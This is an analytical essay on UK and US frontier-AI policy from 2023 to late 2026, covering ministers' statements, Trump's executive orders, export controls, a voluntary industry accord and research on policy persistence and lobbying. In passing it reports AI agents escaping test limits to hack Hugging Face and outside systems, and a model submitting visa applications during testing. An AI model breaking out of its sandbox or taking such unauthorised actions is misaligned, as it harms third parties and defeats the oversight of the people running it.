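Andy Burnham's government, in office since 20 July 2026, has talked about the danger from powerful AI far more than Starmer's did. It gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings, and for a while it seemed open to a law. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

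Narayan sounded less open at Labour's conference soon afterwards, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said this overstated the law, because developers can buy licences and those without them usually risk only a civil lawsuit. Narayan's argument also misses the main problem, because the models that worry ministers come from the United States.

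On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He called for international agreement on four principles: that people can control AI systems, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact". He also created, and will chair, a cabinet committee on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

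Burnham asked developers to be open and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but none of this requires companies to do anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that the government would seek an international agreement before legislating at home.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December and rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to have models tested before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

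A cyber security bill already before Parliament comes closest to creating a new legal duty. Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Британия ужесточит контроль над технологиями искусственного интеллекта* (2026) quotes a British government statement from October that the bill would cover the reporting of serious incidents caused by AI failures. Burnham's summary of the bill in November mentioned the reporting of cyber attacks but not of AI failures.

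### The reasons ministers give

Starmer's ministers said AI has too many uses for one law. In the Lords debate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators understand their sectors and should regulate AI where it is used. She pointed to online safety and data protection laws that already apply to AI.

This is a reasonable case against a single regulator for all AI, the subject of the debate, but it does not explain why Labour dropped a much narrower promise about a few developers. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said some of the most serious risks arise while a company is building a model. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company kept from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. A hospital or bank regulator could not have dealt with that risk.

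Burnham's ministers argue instead that Britain is too small to act alone. Reynolds told the BBC that with a law, Britain might have "lost access to the frontier models". He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

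Other cases give each of them some support. Apple withdrew a security feature from British users when the government ordered it to weaken its encryption, so a company may well hold back a product, but Apple kept selling phones in Britain. Lord Black, a newspaper executive, noted in the Lords debate that Google had just given publishers worldwide more control over their work after the British competition regulator imposed new requirements on its search engine. A testing law would be hardest to enforce against models like Mythos, which a developer can share with a few chosen partners without selling them to the British public.

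The government has been less cautious with other technology companies. Kendall told MPs in July that social media platforms "had their chance to make it safe and they failed", and that she would ban them from serving under-16s. Most of those companies are American too. But British security agencies want early access to new AI models so they can learn what the models can do before criminals get them, and they need no such access to social media platforms.

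### Who pressed for delay, and who for a law

No published document shows an AI company asking ministers to drop the bill, but the companies had plenty of access. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his November statement, and planned to speak to OpenAI's. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as building closer relations with testing bodies, and sees a wider effort to avoid strict British and American rules.

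People have also moved between government and the industry. Sunak sought official advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in September 2026 and at first planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Byrne then asked how the government came to approve the arrangement, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Both men took these jobs after the decisions they had influenced, so the jobs are not evidence that Anthropic shaped those decisions.

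The evidence of American influence is better, though much of it concerns what British ministers feared Washington might do. Those fears grew in 2026. On 12 June the US government barred non-Americans, including cyber defenders in allied countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models. It lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to the British institute, although it gave comparable American organisations access. The Financial Times reported that no developer had withheld a major model from the institute before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported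 that British officials feared Washington would become the only place where governments review such models.

These events weaken the case for staying voluntary as well as supporting it. Britain had passed no AI law, and it lost access anyway.

Ministers may also have wanted to delay the law even without industry pressure. The government had promised growth, which gave it reason to court AI investment. The academics Jirotka and Grieman (2025) attribute the hesitation to fear of "hobbling a potential cash cow".

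The campaign for a law has grown. More than 100 members of both Houses have backed ControlAI, a group that wants binding rules on the most powerful models. In Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by Clement-Jones, 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for a treaty on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said in December that testing before release should become normal.

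### Why the institute survived

Labour inherited a nearly finished bill for the smoking ban and a working AI testing institute from Sunak, but it would have had to write the AI law from scratch.

By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The institute had recruited people from AI companies, some of whom gave up far higher pay, and a minister who closed it could not easily have hired them back. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Starmer on AI.

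The security services have a direct use for the AI Security Institute. Some of its staff came from intelligence agencies, its interim director used to work at GCHQ, and it shares findings with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its change of name from the AI Safety Institute in 2025 made it easier to defend to a government that cared more about security than about AI ethics.

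AI companies had little reason to lobby against the AI Security Institute. It cannot stop a release or fine anyone, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. They get skilled testing in return for giving it access. Baroness Lloyd said the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. A binding law would have given the same companies deadlines, penalties and a regulator whose requests they could not refuse.

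The lack of legal powers therefore helped the institute survive, but also limits what it can do. Developers choose whether to share a model before launch and whether to tell the public that they have. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called Anthropic's disclosure that it had done so "a rare move". Developers' promises to the public are no more binding. In 2025 a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company told TIME that it was keeping them, and cited testing by the institute.

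The institute's dependence on goodwill has also become an argument against the bill. Officials fear that the institute could lose early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to Guardian reporting that Constantin cites. As voluntary testing becomes more useful, ministers think they have more to lose by making it compulsory.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, has proposed making the institute a statutory body, because a future government could close or repurpose it "overnight". A determined majority could still repeal the statute, as New Zealand's repeal of its smoking law showed, but ministers would have to ask Parliament openly. The statute would guarantee access to models only if it also gave the institute the power to demand that access.

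### The tests so far

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI testing institute (Sunak) | Yes | Yes, under Starmer and Burnham, with a new name | Yes, when companies agree to it |
| Binding rules for frontier developers (Starmer) | No, absent from the 2026 King's Speech | Burnham has not revived them | No |
| International safeguards (Burnham) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Not yet, as the G20 has still to discuss them |

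The November 2026 budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, so the institute looks safe for now. Burnham's compact will be harder to secure in 2027, because it needs both the United States and China to agree. Even if they do, a G20 agreement would not bind AI companies in Britain unless Parliament passed the kind of law Reynolds has just rejected.

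## Frontier AI in the United States: from Biden's order to Trump's

Joe Biden required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, and Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. Sixteen months later, Trump signed an order inviting the same companies to show officials their most capable models before release. His administration has since forced one company to temporarily withdraw two models and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, but Trump still refuses to slow AI development.

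### Biden's commitments and order 14110

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same ground, but nobody could penalise a company for breaking them.

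Biden added a legal duty on 30 October 2023 with executive order 14110. Most of the order instructed federal agencies. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The part that applied directly to companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents collect information from industry for national defence.

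Under that part, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The company had to describe how it protected the model and share its safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. By outside estimates, no model released by then had reached 10²⁶ operations, so Biden was preparing for the next generation of models.

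The order did not let the government stop a release. Republicans still objected that Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to cover software, and Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. Like the ban on menthol cigarettes, the rule was unfinished when Biden left office.

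### What was left after 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of his inauguration, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The duty to report ended immediately because it depended on the order. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and undo whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

Other parts of Biden's policy survived, because revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already built or published. The voluntary commitments had no legal form, so there was nothing to revoke. Biden's computing threshold also remained in use after his order was revoked. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois used the same figure, 10²⁶ operations, to define a frontier model, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*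 (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The federal testing centre was the most important part of Biden's AI policy to survive under Trump. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It is part of NIST, the federal standards institute, and its first job was to write guidance and test models for dangerous abilities. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

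Trump's Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The department told CAISI to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. It also wanted the centre to help resist foreign regulation of American companies. The testing agreements remained voluntary. By May 2026 the department had announced agreements with frontier developers for testing before release, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

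CAISI probably survived for some of the same reasons as the British institute, including that it has no power to block a model and is useful for security work.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. If defenders get such a model first, they can repair the flaws it finds. Attackers could use the same model to break into systems whose owners do not yet know of the flaws. This gave the government a practical reason to see powerful models early, whatever its general view of regulation.

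Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took an unusually large part in the response. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft order that emerged was much milder. It mostly concerned the government's own cyber defences and set up a voluntary process for showing new models to officials.

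On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying in, the White House cancelled it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein name only David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who called Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. Lennett describes an overnight campaign that also included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Lennett attributes the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to Sacks, while Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to an unnamed source who was explaining Trump's decision. Sacks appears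 in both accounts, so his involvement is better supported than Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and help China catch up. Trump had refused to sign his vaping policy at a similarly late stage in 2019, also after warnings from allies. In 2026, however, others on his own side pressed him to do more. Bessent and other officials reportedly wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

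### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed order 14409 on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The text was nearly identical to the draft, with one important change. The draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the final order cut this to 30 days. Taking part was voluntary in both versions.

The National Security Agency (NSA) first uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will qualify, the developer can give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners, who get the model next to strengthen important systems such as those of banks and utilities. As Latham & Watkins stress, the 30 days come before the release to these partners,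 not the public release, so the public could wait longer.

The order also rules out reading this part of it as permission to require licenses for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models, according to the full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The draft already contained this clause.

The shorter window meant that officials would have fewer models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies released six models in one recent three-month period. If the government had reviewed each for 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time, compared with about two if each review had lasted 30 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that 90 days was a real drawback, because a company that took part would release its model later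 than a rival that did not.

Lobbying probably caused the cut to the review period, since Sacks's reported complaint was partly about delay and the period was the main thing that changed. But Trump also dislikes regulation, and officials who wanted the order may have offered him a shorter review so that he would sign it. The counter-lobbying seems to have weakened this policy without stopping it, as happened with flavoured vapes in January 2020.

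The new order also left CAISI with a smaller role than its earlier work might suggest. The NSA decides which models count as covered, and the order does not name CAISI. NIST's director is only one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. Since the tests are classified, the public may never learn the threshold that replaced Biden's published number.

### Export controls and a delayed launch

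In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to remove both from public access, probably because an online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign.

The department could act quickly because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement to ask for public comments and has limited the courts' power to review them. The controls of June 2026 applied to two products from one company, whereas the export controls that Bill Clinton's officials used to restrict encryption in the 1990s applied to every company that made it.

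The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together quickly. Trump had already signed his order when the government imposed the controls, but agencies had until August to design the voluntary process, so there was no agreed procedure to follow.

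On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. These details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

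Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

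### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system, in which a company may not release a product until the government gives permission. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, other companies could hardly treat a request to delay a launch as optional.

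The Center for American Progress also suspects a political motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk". A secret process would let a president favour friends and punish enemies, for example by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's. But the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

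Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October one on the unpublished framework, so the two are not independent. But people other than Trump's opponents have made the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street criticised the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" as soon as Trump signed the order, before the Commerce Department had restricted anything. He feared that officials would use open-ended orders to gain control over other parts of AI development, including what models may write. Senator Bernie Sanders worried about the opposite, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

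The administration's case starts with the clause that rules out compulsory licensing. Officials describe the process as collaboration with companies to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. In September, Vice President JD Vance praised this approach as preferable to regulating AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration could add that its export controls rest on a separate law, which presidents of both parties have used to protect national security, and that it lifted them within weeks.

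Each description fits only part of the evidence. The government has shown that it can take a model away from the public, a power well beyond what order 14409 describes. But the published evidence of control over releases comes mainly from two episodes in one summer, and no public rule requires every developer to get permission before a release. If officials published the framework, it would be easier to tell whether those episodes were exceptions.

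Because the practice is informal, a future president could end it by no longer making requests, without having to repeal anything. A president who wanted to continue it could still threaten companies with export controls.

### A call to slow down, and Trump's answer

By September several companies had reported that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading firms to slow down. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the danger. The industry was therefore divided in its lobbying, and some of the companies with most to lose from a slowdown supported it.

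Trump refused on 29 September. He said at an event in Washington that he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution. He told reporters that companies had to police themselves, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. He also described AI as a race with China in which there was no second place. The two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw no reason to do more while America was ahead.

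That answer was consistent with what he had said when he cancelled the signing in May. His administration's actions had varied much more than his speeches, from a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal and back to voluntary measures. He kept the same public position on limits despite the AI incidents and the executives' warnings.

### The accord of 29 September

On the same day, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch that day, but neither company signed, although both had joined Biden's commitments in 2023.

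The text of the accord fills one page, with the signatures on another. It sets out four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. This includes risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
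- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duty now, though Trump called it "morally binding". It allows for the agreed steps to become laws or regulations "over time".

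Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the signatories were already taking such steps or had promised to. The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments; for example, it leaves out the marking of AI-generated content. But it goes further on how companies should supervise themselves, particularly through their boards.

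The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had settled. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only regulation, legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

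Self-policing has a weakness: each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. A board committee has a duty to the company's shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late. The checks still have some value, since a serious accident would also cost shareholders money, but a company under pressure from competitors could meet all four terms and still take a large risk.

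### Deadlines without a law

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose jobs include following up on the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

The task force soon went beyond the accord's wording. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, it told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that delays in reporting "will not be tolerated". Yet the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account cited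 by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies may have learned from the June controls to take such a warning seriously even without a law behind it.

At that meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after the meeting, to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

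On 3 December the six companies accepted the first deadlines for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. According to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, which is a weaker promise. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has judged whether its controls work.

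### How each step has fared

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments of 2023 (Biden) | Yes | On paper, since there was no order to revoke | In part, with no enforcement |
| Order 14110 (Biden) | Yes | No, Trump revoked it on his first day | In part, until then |
| Federal testing centre (Biden) | Yes | Yes, with a new name and a narrower role | Yes, when companies agree |
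| Draft order of May 2026 (Trump) | No, replaced by a weaker version | Not tested | No |
| Order 14409 (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | In part, though the framework is secret |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable (Trump) | No, lifted in less than three weeks | Not tested | Yes, while they lasted |
| Government requests to stage releases (Trump) | Unclear after GPT-5.6 | Not yet tested | At least once |
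| Refusal to limit AI development (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Mostly, apart from the June controls |
| Accord of September 2026 (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Just beginning |

Order 14110 is the only one of these policies that a new president has formally revoked. Order 14409 is also an executive order, so Trump's successor could revoke it just as quickly in January 2029. Revoking it would formally remove less, because Biden's order required companies to report, while Trump's only invites them to cooperate.

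Both presidents responded to the government's need for early information about powerful new models, and revoking an order did not remove that need. Trump abolished the reports that would have provided this information, but after Mythos his officials wanted to see such models early too. They had to rebuild that access through voluntary agreements, private requests and, briefly, export controls. A future president who revokes order 14409 may face the same problem when the next model with dangerous abilities appears.

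## What larger studies find about repeal and lobbying

Several researchers have tracked what happened to hundreds or thousands of laws, executive orders, lobbying campaigns and election promises. Most of the American policies they studied lasted once a government or voters had adopted them.

### How a yearly risk adds up

If policies have the same chance of repeal, r, every year, the share still in force after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

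| Yearly chance of repeal | Standing after 4 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 1% |

A policy with a 5% yearly risk will therefore probably last two four-year presidential terms, while one with a 20% risk probably won't last even one. In practice, the risk tends to rise when power changes hands and fall as a policy gets older.

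The political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied American federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that programmes became more vulnerable as the party make-up of Congress moved away from what it had been when they began. Describing these results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes would get through their first decade without doing either.

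That figure overstates the risk of repeal, because it also counts programmes that Congress changed but kept. Spending programmes also differ from regulations in that they need money from Congress but have recipients who will defend them, whereas a regulation mostly creates costs for the companies it covers.

### Which executive orders presidents revoke

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied American executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate how conditions changed the chance that an order of a given age would be revoked. Later presidents were more likely to revoke an order when they disagreed with the president who had signed it.

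Researchers who extended her data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, found that presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress, perhaps because such presidents had less need to compromise.

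New presidents usually start by revoking a small number of their predecessor's orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's when he took office in 2017.

Presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. A revocation may also come too late to reverse an order's effects. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already scrapped most of the equipment, and police forces did not get more of it.

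These figures count only formal changes, so they miss orders that a president ignores without revoking. About 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data come from a single clean-up in 1986, when Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive. Thrower's main results weaken without it. Many orders are also routine, so the average order is a poor guide to a famous one that the next president has campaigned against, such as Joe Biden's order on AI.

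### Referendums that nearly went the other way

Popular policies pass more easily and probably also last longer, so a high survival rate among enacted policies doesn't prove that enacting them is why they are still in force. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by comparing measures that barely passed in American state referendums with measures that barely failed. The data cover more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

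The method, called regression discontinuity, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. If one measure gets 50.5% of the vote and another gets 49.5%, bad weather or a late advertisement could have swapped their results. Because passing is nearly random this close to the line, the two groups should be alike in other ways, and a gap between them decades later is probably an effect of passing.

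In symbols, let v be a measure's vote share minus the share it needed to pass. Let Y be 1 if the policy is in force t years later and 0 if it isn't. The effect of passing is the jump in the average of Y at v = 0:

effect = (average Y just above v = 0) − (average Y just below v = 0).

Freitas-Groff estimated this jump from measures within 2.5 percentage points of the line. The method would fail if campaigners could control the count precisely enough to choose which side of the line a measure landed on, but that is hard in a statewide vote.

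Passing a close vote raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, nearly 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force. Nearly 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because many of them passed at a later attempt, mostly in the first few decades.

If policies disappeared at a constant rate, 80% survival over a century would mean losing about 0.2% of them a year. This is far below the annual rate of 4% to 5% for federal programmes, partly because the studies count different things. Freitas-Groff treats a policy as still in force if some version of it is, while a federal programme that changes a lot counts as having mutated.

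Laws passed by referendum can also be harder to change than other laws. In some states, such as California, legislators generally need voters' approval to change a law that voters proposed and passed. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums. But in Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, so winning the first vote may matter less there.

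### Neglect or new defenders?

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to people losing interest after the vote. There was no sign that policies created their own supporters or that voters changed their minds. Policies that affected more people directly, or had more news coverage before the campaign, were somewhat less persistent.

Patashnik gives a different explanation in *Reforms at Risk*, arguing that reforms made for the general public last when they break up the old network of officials, legislators and lobbyists around a policy and change the politics of the issue. He bases this on American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, welfare and government purchasing. Kelman (2008) points out in a column about the book that these reforms did not have strong interest groups behind them.

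Airline deregulation fits this argument. In 1978 Congress passed a law to end federal control of fares and routes, and it later closed the agency that had set them. Airlines that wanted their old protection back no longer had that agency to lobby. By contrast, when Congress passed a law in 1996 to separate farm subsidies from crop prices, the farm lobby and its allies in Congress remained in place. When prices fell, Congress voted for emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies linked to prices.

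Six cases are too few to show how often reforms fail, and it is easier to find reasons for a reform's success once the result is known. But Patashnik's account probably fits technology regulation better than Freitas-Groff's, because a company that pays every year to comply with a rule is less likely to forget it than voters are to forget a ballot measure.

An executive order might also create defenders. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a mathematical model in which a sympathetic president acts alone to help a weak interest group. This starts a feedback loop that softens opposition to the policy, so the policy can last under later presidents. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

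### Does the richer side win?

To avoid studying only famous lobbying fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of lobbying organisations, with the most active ones more likely to be selected. They asked a lobbyist from each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues with 214 competing sides. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

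Baumgartner and colleagues found that about 60% of the lobbying campaigns they studied failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. On each issue, the side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how they measured resources. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success.

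Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls recruited consumer groups to make their campaign more sympathetic. A side may also spend more when its opponent looks likely to win. Money could therefore matter a great deal even if the richer side wins only half the time, because a side that stopped spending might lose.

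Government officials made up about 40% of the advocates in the study, so the security agencies' campaign against encryption was less unusual than it may seem. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, helped a side more consistently than money did.

The study has limits as evidence on counter-lobbying. It probably undercounts disputes that only an agency or a court handled, which are common once a law has passed. It also predates the super PACs that crypto companies have since used. Its sample contains only issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it misses people who cannot afford to lobby. According to a Cato Institute review, money doesn't guarantee victory but does assure "a place in the Washington game".

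### Election promises

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) checked over 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted only promises specific enough to test, which excluded statements such as "We support fair treatment for all".

In the article's accepted manuscript, which covers slightly fewer campaigns than the published version, Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties had at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 promises, or 59%. The rate was highest, at 89%, for promises to leave something as it was, and about 56% for all other promises.

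Britain's governing parties kept 86% of their promises at least partly, one of the highest rates. The five British governments held office between 1974 and 1997, and each began with one party in control of Parliament. American presidents' parties kept over 60%. Coalition parties generally did worse, especially those that did not provide the prime minister. By this standard, Labour's failure to deliver its promised law on frontier AI is unusual, since it too governed alone with a large majority.

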